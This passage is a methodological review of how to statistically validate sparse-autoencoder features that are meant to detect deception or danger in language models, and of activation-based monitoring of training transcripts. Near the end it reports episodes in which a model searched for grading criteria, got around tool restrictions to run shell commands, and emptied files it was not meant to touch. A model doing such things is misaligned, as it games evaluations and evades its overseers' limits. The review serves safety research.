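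*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies SAEs to a particle physics network, labels each feature by the stage of testing it has reached. A feature that correlates with a concept in the discovery data is a "candidate". It becomes "validated" only after passing further tests and comparisons with matched controls, and "causal" only if changing it also has a large and specific effect on the network's output. By this standard, many reported deception features would be candidates.

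### Knockoffs

Splitting leaves only part of the data for the test. The knockoff method uses all of it, by giving every feature a synthetic competitor. Enkhbayar was the first to apply it to SAE features. It has four steps:

1. For each feature, create a synthetic copy without looking at the labels on the data (here, whether each text is positive or negative). The copies must have the same correlations with one another as the real features have. More precisely, swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of the whole collection unchanged.
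2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the real features and the copies together.
3. Give each feature $j$ a score, $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the model's coefficient for the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ its coefficient for the copy.
4. Select every feature with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest value of $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{\max(1,\, N_+(t))} \le q.$$

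Here $q$ is the target false discovery rate, $N_+(t)$ is the number of features with scores of $t$ or more, and $N_-(t)$ is the number with scores of $-t$ or less. An unrelated feature is no more useful to the model than its copy, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. $N_-(t)$ therefore estimates how many unrelated features have scores of $t$ or more. Adding one to $N_-(t)$ makes the guarantee hold for any sample size.

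This method counts a feature as "unrelated" if it adds no information about the label beyond what the other tested features provide. This can remove some confounds. For example, if a feature tracks deception only because both tend to occur with dialogue, it counts as unrelated when a dialogue feature is also tested. But two identical deception features would both count as unrelated too, because neither adds information to the other.

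Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, through Pythia-70M, a very small language model. He kept 512 of the dictionary's 32,768 features, those with the highest average activation, because estimating the correlations between features reliably takes more sentences than features. With a target FDR of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features.

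With 129 features selected, the formula's numerator can be at most 12.9, so at most 11 features can have scores of −0.158 or below. Enkhbayar reports that the 383 rejected features had an average score of 0.011 and a standard deviation of 0.089. If those scores followed a bell curve, about 11 would fall below −0.158, which is consistent with that limit.

The paper's results don't fully support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 25% of the 512 features encode sentiment and the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". A feature can also miss the threshold because the evidence for it is weak or because it duplicates another feature, and the paper's scores suggest that this happened. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive and 180 were zero or negative. Scores for unrelated features should split evenly, so the surplus of 152 positive scores is a rough lower estimate of how many features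 carry real information. The selected list probably contains about 117 of those, after allowing for 12 false ones, which would leave at least 35 or so real features among the rejected.

Enkhbayar's method of building the copies can make such misses more common. It sets a single limit on how much any copy may differ from its original, and the most redundant combination of features determines that limit. If a few features nearly duplicate each other, every copy has to stay close to its original, and the model can't easily tell the copies from the originals.

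Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative scores as "actively misleading", but a feature isn't misleading just because its copy happened to get a larger coefficient. Unrelated features are expected to get negative scores by chance, and the threshold formula depends on having some.

He also reports that the selected features' scores were on average 5.4 times as large as those of the rejected ones, ignoring signs, and says that a ratio of two or three is usually considered meaningful. Some separation is guaranteed, because the method selects features by their scores. Selecting the top quarter of bell-shaped noise would give a ratio of about two, well below 5.4.

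More seriously, the 10% guarantee holds only if the copies come from the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, but SAE features aren't Gaussian. The third-ranked feature, for example, fired on only 5.2% of sentences and was zero on the rest. A Gaussian copy with the same mean and variance would almost never be exactly zero, and it would be negative on more than 40% of sentences, whereas real features are never negative. When copies are recognisably different from the originals, an unrelated feature may no longer be equally likely to beat its copy or lose to it, so the actual false discovery rate could be higher or lower than 10%. The copies are also random, and Enkhbayar used only one random seed, so a different seed might select a somewhat different list.

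The choice of 512 features matters even more in a search for features related to danger. The filter left out more than 98% of the dictionary and favoured features that fire often. Seven of the ten top-ranked features fired on more than half of all sentences. A feature that fires only when a model hides its aims would almost certainly not be among the 512. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter may miss rare but important features.

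The threshold formula also makes features for rare concepts hard to detect. Even if no feature has a negative score, the numerator is one, so the method must select at least ten features or none at a target of 10%, and at least 20 or none at 5%. If a dictionary contains three deception features and nothing else related to deception, the method will usually report nothing, however strong the evidence for those three.

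### E-values and the e-BH rule

An e-value measures evidence as the final amount from a bet. A researcher starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. Fair bets make no money on average, so if the null hypothesis is true, the expected final amount is at most one dollar. The chance of ending with $1/\alpha$ dollars or more is therefore at most $\alpha$. For example, an e-value of 20 is at least as strong as a p-value of 0.05.

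Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model needs a certain feature to answer correctly. The researcher removes the feature on one prompt after another and records whether the right answer becomes more or less likely. Assume that the two outcomes are equally likely if the feature doesn't matter. Starting with $1, the researcher bets 80% of the money on "less likely" each time, at even odds, so a win multiplies the money by 1.8 and a loss multiplies it by 0.2. After 18 wins and two losses, the researcher has about $1,570.

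The researcher can stop collecting data at any point and the guarantee still holds, because no stopping rule can make a series of fair bets profitable on average. With ordinary p-values, somebody who keeps adding data until the p-value falls below 0.05 will produce far more than 5% false positives. The freedom to stop at any point would be useful in research on deception, where confirmed cases may arrive slowly and a researcher will want to check the results along the way.

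Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, computes an e-value for each feature by comparing the model's behaviour with and without it. To control the false discovery rate across features, Khera uses a rule called e-BH. It sorts the $K$ e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k},$$

and reports the first $k$ features.

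The proof uses the fact that if the rule reports $R$ features, each has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha R)$. An unrelated feature with e-value $e_i$ therefore adds $1/R \le \alpha e_i/K$ to the false share if it is reported. The average of $e_i$ is at most one for an unrelated feature, so each adds at most $\alpha/K$ on average, and all of them together add at most $\alpha$. This argument holds however the features depend on each other. Benjamini-Hochberg needs an extra factor of about 18 to get the same guarantee for 34 million features.

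Khera tested the rule on GPT-2 small, an old language model, using a standard task called indirect object identification, in which the model should complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Of 89 candidate features, the rule selected six at a target FDR of 5%. Five of the six had published interpretations that fitted the task. Selecting a single feature at this target requires an e-value of $89/0.05 = 1{,}780$, while selecting six requires an e-value of about 297 for each.

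The requirement grows in proportion to the number of features tested, but money in a successful series of bets grows exponentially with the number of bets. The last column of the table uses the betting example above for a feature whose removal makes the right answer less likely on nine out of ten prompts.

| Features tested | E-value for one discovery | E-value for each of six | Prompts for one discovery |
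|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 1,780 | 297 | about 20 |
| 24,576 | 490,000 | 82,000 | about 36 |
| 34 million | 680 million | 113 million | about 55 |

Going from 89 candidates to 34 million features therefore takes less than three times as many prompts. Computation is the larger obstacle, since the researcher must rerun the model for each feature removed. The researcher can skip features that don't fire on a prompt, because removing them changes nothing. But with up to 300 features firing on each token, 55 prompts of 20 tokens each could still take 330,000 runs. For transcripts thousands of tokens long, the researcher would first have to choose candidates using other data.

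Khera also ran the procedure on an artificial task where the right features were known. It was better at finding features with large effects than those with small ones. With a target of 5% false discoveries, it made none in ten runs, so it is probably stricter than it needs to be and may be missing real features.

Knockoffs with Gaussian copies selected no features on the same GPT-2 data. Sparse activations may be the cause, but the selection threshold is a simpler possible explanation. If Khera used Enkhbayar's threshold formula with a target of 5%, the method would have had to select at least 20 features or none, and e-BH found only six. The methods also differ in that knockoffs select features that help predict an outcome, whereas Khera's test selects features whose removal changes it.

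*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies betting methods to single claims about a model's internals. It uses them to calculate confidence intervals for the results of interventions, and the intervals stay valid even if a researcher checks the results as they come in. The betting version was 10 to 30 times as efficient at confirming a claim as a simpler method. In tests that included the same GPT-2 task, some apparent differences between interpretability methods had no statistical support.

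### Corrected searches in other fields

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses SAE features to analyse social-science experiments in which people answer open-ended questions. The method runs each answer through an SAE with roughly 10,000 features and records which features fired at least once. It then tests whether each feature appears more often in the treatment group than in the control group.

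Carlson limits the probability of making $k$ or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses $k$ in advance. With $k = 1$, this probability is the family-wise error rate. He avoids Benjamini-Hochberg because the dependence between features is too complicated to justify its assumptions, and knockoffs because they need a known distribution.

To find the threshold, the method generates scores with no real effects in them. It multiplies each participant's deviations from the feature averages by a random number, then adds them up over participants for each feature. Each participant has one random number for all features, which preserves the correlations between them. The method repeats this many times, records the $k$-th largest score each time, and uses the 95th percentile of those scores as the threshold. At least $k$ unrelated features can pass only if the $k$-th largest of their scores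 exceeds the threshold, which should happen in about 5% of experiments.

A researcher can convert this into a limit on the share of false features. Suppose 100 features pass with $k = 5$, so probably no more than four are false. The researcher can then add the next six features on the list. Even if all six are false, that makes at most ten false features out of 106, so the researcher can have 95% confidence that fewer than 10% are false. An ordinary FDR guarantee covers only the average over many searches, and the share in any one search can be much higher.

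The theory works only for small $k$, so Carlson suggests checking the chosen $k$ with a placebo test. The researcher randomly assigns participants to imaginary treatment groups and runs the whole procedure. Any discoveries are false, and if there are many more than $k$, $k$ is too large.

Because existing labels often fit new kinds of text badly, Carlson also writes new labels from the texts in the experiment and scores them on held-out texts. He scores each label by the accuracy of its predictions, which is a poor measure for rare features. If a feature fires in 1% of texts, a label that matches no texts scores 99%. Carlson also defines precision and recall, which don't have this problem, but uses accuracy in his applications.

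*Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (2025) applies a similar idea to randomised trials in ecology. It addresses both the number of tests and the problem of a single effect showing up in many features at once. Its procedure repeatedly divides the data into groups to separate those features.

Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, tested ordinary neurons instead of SAE features, in a network that makes predictions from tables of hospital data. They compared its 4,608 neurons with up to 660 diagnoses, or about three million pairs. To correct for the search, they shuffled the diagnoses among patients and recorded the best score from each shuffle. Fewer than 1% of neurons passed the corrected test.

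Their test required a neuron to be selective as well as informative. They measured how much information a neuron carried about each diagnosis, then calculated what share of the total was about a single diagnosis. A search for danger features could apply the same test to deception, fiction, accusations and secrecy, and reject a feature that is as informative about fiction as about deception. The test covers only the listed concepts, so it would not catch a feature that tracks a confound nobody thought to list.

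A study of the same GPT-2 task that Khera used shows that a confound can badly mislead even a properly corrected search. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran 300 prompts through the model and looked for features that fired more strongly on the 61 prompts where it gave the wrong name. They tested 24,576 features with the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/N$, the next smallest with $\alpha/(N-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Holm controls the family-wise error rate, as Bonferroni does, but is slightly less strict. 146 features passed.

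The top feature fired about 56 times as strongly on failures as on successes, with a corrected p-value below $10^{-10}$. Its label was "cryptographic keys", which scored 96 out of 100. The feature fired more on failures because it responded to the word "keys". In 45 of the prompts, one person gave another "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those, compared with only 19 of the other 255. Removing the feature did not restore the model's accuracy.

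The feature's link to failure was far too strong to be chance, and splitting the 300 prompts in half would not have removed the link, because both halves would have contained "the keys". The next nine features had nearly the same effect size as the first, so they may have been responding to the same 45 prompts. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new sets of prompts from five random seeds, the model kept failing on "the keys", but this feature ranked first only once.

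None of these studies searched for deception or danger features. They used outcomes that are easy to record in large numbers, such as a review's rating, a speaker's party or the correct name in a sentence. Even the smallest of the three real-world datasets in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* had 4,400 held-out examples, and collecting that many confirmed lies would take much more work.

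## Testing selected features with counterexamples and interventions

The "cryptographic keys" feature passed a strict correction, but removing it didn't restore the model's accuracy. Interventions like this are also the strongest defence of reported features. Researchers can add a feature's direction to the model's activations (steering) or remove the feature (ablation). The argument is that if strengthening a "deception" feature makes a model lie more, the feature must be more than a coincidence of the test prompts.

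With suitable controls, a change in behaviour under steering shows that the feature's direction influences the output, but it doesn't establish that the feature represents the intended concept, because a confounded feature can change behaviour too. Steering also uses only the direction stored in the SAE's decoder, whereas the encoder determines when the feature fires. A feature could therefore steer a model towards lying and still detect lies poorly.

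### Why more data makes a confound look better

Suppose a feature's average activity differs between deceptive and honest texts by $d$ standard deviations, a measure known as Cohen's $d$. With $n$ texts of each kind, the expected score in sigmas is about

$$Z \approx d\sqrt{n/2}.$$

A confound with a large effect, $d = 0.8$, reaches the 5.9-sigma threshold for 34 million features with about 110 texts of each kind. A small effect, $d = 0.2$, needs about 1,700, and a very small one, $d = 0.05$, needs about 28,000. The formula is the same whether the difference comes from deception or the number of quotation marks, so any confound will pass the threshold with enough data.

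### Counterexamples to "reasoning" features

Ma, Liang and colleagues looked directly for confounds in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026). Several earlier studies had found features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and had interpreted them as reasoning features. Ma and colleagues repeated this kind of search in 22 configurations (combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset). They compared 1,000 short excerpts of reasoning with 1,000 excerpts of general text, and kept the 100 features with the largest $d$ in each configuration.

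Across the 14 configurations in their main results, the average $d$ of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. By the formula above, that is roughly 15 to 23 sigma, so typical candidates would easily pass a correction for the size of any existing dictionary.

Ma and colleagues first tested the features with token injection. For each feature, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most in the reasoning texts, and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. They tried several ways of inserting them, such as putting three words at the start, scattering them through the text, or including the words that usually came before them. If a feature represents reasoning, adding a word like "therefore" to text without reasoning shouldn't activate it.

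Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the candidates fired more after an injection. This is a generous test of whether a feature responds to words, because it counts effects as small as $d = 0.2$ and uses each feature's most successful injection. Of the 1,400 candidates in the main results, about 44% showed large effects ($d$ of 0.8 or more) and about 26% showed no meaningful response.

Ma and colleagues then used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples to the features that had passed. It received the texts and words that activated a feature and proposed what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of test:

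- text without reasoning that fitted the proposed pattern, which counted as a counterexample if the feature fired at more than half of its maximum strength on the reasoning samples
- paraphrases of reasoning that had activated the feature, which counted if its activity fell below 5% of that maximum

The process ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features tested this way in the main results qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and the model classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. No feature qualified in the other eight configurations either. Some features responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

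All 248 features failed, but the test is hard to pass. A language model with ten attempts may be able to find counterexamples to almost any feature, including one that is useful in practice. The failure of every reasoning feature would be more informative if a positive control showed that features for simple concepts, such as French text, usually survive the same ten rounds. The counterexamples refute the claim that a feature tracks reasoning itself, but not the weaker claim that it is often active during reasoning. They also don't measure how often a feature misfires on ordinary text.

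Ma and colleagues also offer a theory of why SAEs might favour such cues. Suppose the activations during reasoning are the sum of a fixed cue of strength $a$, such as the direction for "wait", and a component that varies with the content of the reasoning and has typical size $b$, spread over $m$ other directions. A penalty on feature activity shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. The cue loses $\lambda/2$, but most of the other component disappears because its typical size in each direction is only $b/\sqrt{m}$.

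With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the cue keeps 90% of its strength. Each of the other coefficients is typically about 0.03, well below the cutoff of 0.1, and Ma and colleagues' bound implies that less than 0.2% of that component's squared size remains. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out how an SAE learns its directions. But if deception also takes many forms and often comes with a few stock phrases, the phrases would be easier for an SAE to represent.

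### How a confound can pass a steering test

A feature for the word "wait" could pass a steering test for reasoning. Strengthening it makes the model write "wait" more often, and the model tends to check its work after writing that word. As Ma and colleagues point out, the feature only triggers an ability the model already had. Similarly, a feature for secretive dialogue might make a model write about conspirators, who then tell lies.

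Ma and colleagues steered one model with its top three reasoning features and measured its accuracy on competition mathematics and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They describe the results as minimal changes or degradations. One feature had little effect, but another lowered the GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing would score about 25% because GPQA questions have four options, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The experiment doesn't show whether a random direction of the same strength would have lowered accuracy as much.

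### Significant features that do nothing

The opposite result, in which a feature predicts a behaviour but has no effect on it, is also common. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B for features linked to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. To separate being wrong from being unsure, they compared questions that a model got wrong with high confidence to those it got right with high confidence. They called a feature a "pure incorrectness" feature if it was more active on the wrong answers but not more active on uncertain ones, with a threshold of $p < 0.05$ for each comparison.

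They then suppressed these features one at a time. This had almost no effect on accuracy for 68% of the 137 features tested in Llama and 42% of the 195 tested in Gemma. "Mostly inert" therefore describes Llama better, although the average change was small in both models, at 0.03 percentage points in Llama and 0.01 in Gemma. Suppressing a single "uncertainty" feature lowered Llama's accuracy by as much as 10 points, so the method can detect features that matter.

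Patel and colleagues conclude that the model has features that track its errors but don't affect its answers. Many of these features may be false discoveries. They acknowledge that they tested thousands of features without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the test was two-sided, an unrelated feature would pass as an incorrectness feature about 2.5% of the time, so about 10,000 unrelated features would be enough to produce all 255 found in Llama. Gemma's 3,778 are harder to attribute to chance, because producing that many would take about 150,000 unrelated features.

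Two other findings fit this explanation. Classifiers built on Llama's incorrectness features predicted which answers were wrong barely better than chance. When Patel and colleagues used a looser definition of confidence, which brought in more questions, only 7.5% of these features stayed in their category, and most of the rest became significant for uncertainty as well.

A real feature can also seem to have no effect because other features carry the same information, or because the researcher suppressed it in the wrong place. Patel and colleagues intervened only at the last token of each question. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence against a feature unless the same method works on features known to matter.

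Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, filtered out likely confounds before intervening. They scored each feature on how much it depended on the letter of the correct option, the prompt template, the order of the answers, and the topic or wording of the question. They rejected any feature that scored in the top fifth on any of these. This and some other requirements cut 81,304 candidates to 2,205. From the best 300 of these, they kept the 55 whose directions pointed most clearly towards or away from the right answer.

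Changing these features in the text of the questions and answer options corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen active features. This difference was statistically significant, but the selected features corrected 35 answers and made 36 correct answers wrong. They influenced the model's choices more than random features did, but did not make its answers more accurate. At the last token of the prompt, the random features had the larger effect. After all the filtering, 26 of the 55 features still had a tag for a possible confound.

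### Why association doesn't determine the effect of an intervention

Suppose two numbers inside a network are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not change the output. Guo and colleagues use this example in a broader argument about searches that rank features by correlation, class averages or tests.

Ordinary prompts show how a model's output changes along the directions in which its activations normally vary, but steering usually pushes the activations in some other direction. Two models could give identical outputs on every ordinary prompt and still respond differently to that push, so collecting more of these prompts doesn't help predict its effect. Guo and colleagues prove that no statistic based only on activations and outputs can determine the size of the effect, or even its sign, unless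 the push stays within the normal variation or the researcher knows more about the model.

A researcher who has the model's weights can also compute the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. Templeton and colleagues used gradients this way in their attribution method. Guo and colleagues compared predictions from gradients with predictions from a linear probe fitted to the activations, testing both on ablations of single features in four model-SAE pairs. The table shows how often each method predicted the correct sign, among ablations that had some effect.

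| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's scores are below 50% partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no effect for features that fired only on earlier tokens. The scores therefore don't show that probes usually get the direction of an effect backwards. The probe's estimates of effect size were also poor. For features chosen by their probe coefficients, the coefficients were typically more than a hundred times as large as the actual response to a small amount of steering.

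Gradients take little compute to calculate, since one backward pass per prompt covers every feature, but they are reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's maximum observed activation, the gradient estimate was badly wrong for most features. Their tasks also had short, definite answers, such as a country's capital, whereas a lie that develops over a long transcript has no single output whose gradient a researcher could take.

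### Large effects from accidental features

Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that ranking features by how much damage their removal does, rather than by correlation, can select some of the least reproducible features in a dictionary. They trained SAEs on ten models, changing only the random seed between runs. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

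The cause is a few enormous values that many language models produce on certain tokens. In the middle layers of the models studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in the activations lay along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction with one feature that points exactly along it. Under a common training objective, it can do equally well with several features that point partly along it, if their other components cancel out. The random seed determines which features reconstruct the direction.

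Removing one of these features disrupts the cancellation and damages the model. In the four models where Delisle and Tan tested this, removing only the components that should have cancelled reproduced 88–100% of the damage. When they removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features recurred between runs in the affected models. Two Gemma 2 models, in which that direction was less dominant, hardly had the problem.

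Delisle and Tan measured damage to the model's general ability to predict text. Researchers searching for deception features would measure something narrower, such as the rate of lying, but general damage can change that too, because a model that can no longer write coherent sentences will tell fewer lies.

### Steering results that are hard to interpret

Anthropic's 2024 demonstrations of steering did much to persuade people that features are meaningful. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to replicate the main results on Llama 3.1, using open SAEs. They reproduced the basic effect, but it was sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context, and they had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. They had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet, the original model, so some of the fragility may come from the different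 model or SAEs.

Ronge and colleagues use a two-part standard for saying that a feature represents a concept. The feature must fire reliably when the concept appears in the input, and manipulating the feature must change the role the concept plays in the output. Counterexamples test the first part, and steering tests the second.

Even a large, specific effect can mislead if the researcher measures the wrong thing. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for features that could make Qwen3.6-27B better at recognising when it doesn't know something. One feature was fairly good at separating people and things the model knew from those it didn't, but steering with it didn't change when the model refused to answer. Removing 200 features together did have an effect, 4 to 8 sigma larger than that of removing 200 random ones.

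Despite its apparent success, the intervention had made the model invent more answers, as Vicentino found by having another model check them. On subjects that the original model knew, the share of incorrect answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. The comparison with random features had correctly shown that these 200 features were different from random ones, but not that they had the effect Vicentino was looking for.

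Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a feature that, when strengthened, had the opposite effect from what its label suggests. In one transcript, an early version of the model lacked the credentials for a task and began searching the computer's memory for them. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time. Strengthening it made the model search for credentials less, mainly because the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Weakening it also reduced the searching, but the model then went about the task by ordinary means.

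In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the misaligned action more common, and greater strengthening made it less common. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the action and the idea that it is wrong, so moderate strengthening prompts the action and greater strengthening triggers a refusal. The explicit refusals support this explanation, as does their appearance at strengths well below those that made the output incoherent. But Anthropic proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and it could fit either an increase or a decrease. It would be more convincing if it predicted the strength at which refusals replace the action in a new set of transcripts.

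A safety team that tested the same feature at only one intervention strength could have found more unsafe behaviour, less of it or no change, depending on the strength it chose. Suppressing a "danger" feature could also stop the model from recognising that an action is dangerous.

### Controls for a steering test

The simplest control is to steer with random directions. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows why this is necessary. At two of the six strengths tested, a random direction shifted the behaviour of interest by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points compared with no steering. The chosen direction shifted it by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. But an effect of seven points would have looked convincing compared with an unsteered model, even though it could have come from a random direction. The experiment used only one random direction, so it doesn't show how much the effects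 of such directions vary.

The control also has to match the strength of the intervention. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering vectors, which come from contrasting examples instead of an SAE, with three kinds of control:

- random directions of the same length
- directions from the same procedure with shuffled labels
- directions that disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount

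The last control is the most demanding, because two directions of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. The real vectors shifted behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, while the average for all three controls was close to zero. Each comparison used only 20 control directions, which is too few to correct for testing many features.

Random directions can be a weak control because most of them don't correspond to anything the model uses. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), strongly suppressing one selected feature caused output on unrelated control tasks to break down in 12.5% of cases, and suppressing three together did so in 20.8%. Random directions of matched size never did. A researcher who compared the features only with random directions might have concluded that suppressing them had a specific effect, when it was disrupting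 the model more generally.

A better comparison uses other features that are active on the same text, as Nourbakhsh and colleagues did. For a deception feature, these should include features for likely confounds, such as fiction, secrecy and accusations. If a fiction feature makes the model lie just as often, the deception feature's label is doubtful. Anthropic used a similar idea when it suppressed directions linked to the model's awareness of being tested. Its control directions came from pairs of sentences unrelated to alignment, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Most of these controls had smaller effects or no statistically significant effect.

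The test should also include tasks where the feature ought to make no difference, and somebody should read the outputs. In Vicentino's experiment, only checking the answers themselves revealed the problem.

### Steering many candidates is also a search

A researcher who steers with 200 features, at five strengths and in two layers, runs 2,000 tests. If none of the features affects lying, about 100 of those tests will pass a threshold of 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold for 2,000 tests is about 4.1 sigma. Suppose steering with a real deception feature raises the rate of lying from 10% to 20%. Its expected score reaches 1.645 sigma with about 70 steered responses and 70 unsteered ones, but reaching 4.1 sigma takes about 410 of each. Testing every combination this way would take more than 800,000 steered responses. Screening first and then confirming a shortlist of 20 on new prompts takes fewer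 responses, with about 200 steered responses per candidate in the confirmation step.

Researchers should count every feature they tried. Anthropic tested what it calls a "large panel" of candidate directions and found three groups that reliably changed how often Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions. Without the size of the panel, a reader can't calculate how many such effects to expect by chance. However, effects in a consistent direction across a whole group of related vectors are less likely to be chance than a single effect, and Anthropic also found matching differences in transcripts without steering.

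Researchers can also measure the effect of selection alone by putting random features through the same process. Patel and colleagues did this when they looked for features whose removal would improve accuracy. They selected 55 features in Llama that each lowered the model's uncertainty without harming accuracy, then removed all of them on new questions. Accuracy rose from 61.91% to 63.01%. Removing random features that had passed the same screening raised it only to 61.96%. In Gemma, removing the selected features raised accuracy by 0.2 points, or about 14 questions out of 7,000, which is much less convincing.

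*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) compared a method that uses an SAE to extract interpretable steering directions with a control that used randomly chosen steering vectors as candidates. Interpretation and filtering left 36 of the SAE's candidates and 13 of an equal number of random ones. The surviving random vectors also beat a standard baseline in five of the seven cases where any survived, so part of the method's apparent success came from the filtering. The 13 survivors aren't all false discoveries, because the random candidates were real steering vectors rather than noise.

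Before steering, a researcher should write down which way they expect the behaviour to change and at what steering strength. Otherwise, they can treat an increase in unsafe actions as evidence that the feature promotes danger and a decrease as evidence that it recognises danger, so a change in either direction counts as a success.

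## Detection thresholds when features monitor many transcripts

Once researchers have chosen danger features, they can run them over thousands or millions of transcripts and read the ones where the features fire strongly. This second search, for transcripts instead of features, produces its own false discoveries. If the behaviour is rare, even a correctly labelled feature can raise mostly false alarms.

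### How Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview this way during training, for the first time at such a scale. The April 2026 system card describes these steps:

1. Start with the features from the automated search described earlier. Besides deception, its concepts included reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended), unsafe behaviour, awareness of being tested, and distress. Researchers added other features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.
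2. Sample transcripts from training at intervals and record the highest strength that each feature reaches on any token.
3. Flag a transcript if this maximum falls in the 99th percentile of a calibration set, meaning that it is higher than in about 99% of that set's transcripts.
4. Have a Claude model sort the flagged transcripts into clusters, and remove clusters with an uninteresting cause, such as fiction.
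5. Pick out the clusters with notable behaviour and review the most concerning ones by hand.

The system card describes three of the episodes this process turned up. In one, the model searched the computer's files for information about how its task would be scored, and found the grading criteria. A "strategic manipulation" feature fired during the search. In another, the model couldn't finish a task in a web browser with the tools it had, so it opened the application finder and used it to run shell commands. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" fired. In the third, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as it considered doing so.

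A reader can judge the first two episodes from the transcripts alone, because looking for the grading criteria and getting around a restriction are worrying whichever features fired. Judging the third depends much more on the feature, because emptying a file is a reasonable workaround when there is no way to delete it. Anthropic was concerned because the model seemed to represent the act as wrong, so rewarding it could teach the model to ignore implied restrictions. That concern is justified only if the feature's label is right and its firing was not a routine false alarm.

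Anthropic presents these episodes, which it says are a few of many, as evidence that this kind of monitoring is useful. The evidence would be stronger with a control. The company could run the same pipeline with features for unrelated concepts, such as cooking, and count the concerning episodes reviewers find. If training transcripts contain enough strange behaviour, reviewers will find some of it no matter which features flag the transcripts.

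Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a section on automated monitoring of activations. The section covers unspoken awareness of misbehaviour, unspoken awareness of being tested or graded, unspoken negative reactions, and the model's motivations for stopping tasks early. The card doesn't report how many features Anthropic monitored, how large the calibration set was or what share of the flags were false. It gives a false-positive rate of about 2% for a different monitor, in tests of whether the model could carry out a hidden task.

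### Many features and rare behaviour

If each feature has its own 99th-percentile threshold, each flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. With $k$ independent features, the share of ordinary transcripts that receive at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.99^k,$$

which is 9.6% for ten features and 63% for 100. Danger features probably aren't independent, since features for secrecy and manipulation may often fire together. If 100 features always fired on the same transcripts, the total would stay at 1%, and if they never did, the total would be 100%. A monitoring team can measure the combined rate by running all the features on ordinary transcripts that it didn't use to set the thresholds.

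A percentile threshold also flags ordinary transcripts. Out of 100,000 of them, about 1,000 will pass a single feature's threshold, and this number will vary by about 30 between batches. Eight real cases would not noticeably change the total, so the number of flags is a poor guide to how often a rare behaviour happens.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 shows it, and a feature flags 80% of those transcripts and 1% of the others. A million transcripts then contain 100 cases, of which the feature flags 80. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 transcripts. Only 80 of the 10,079 flags, or 0.8%, are correct.

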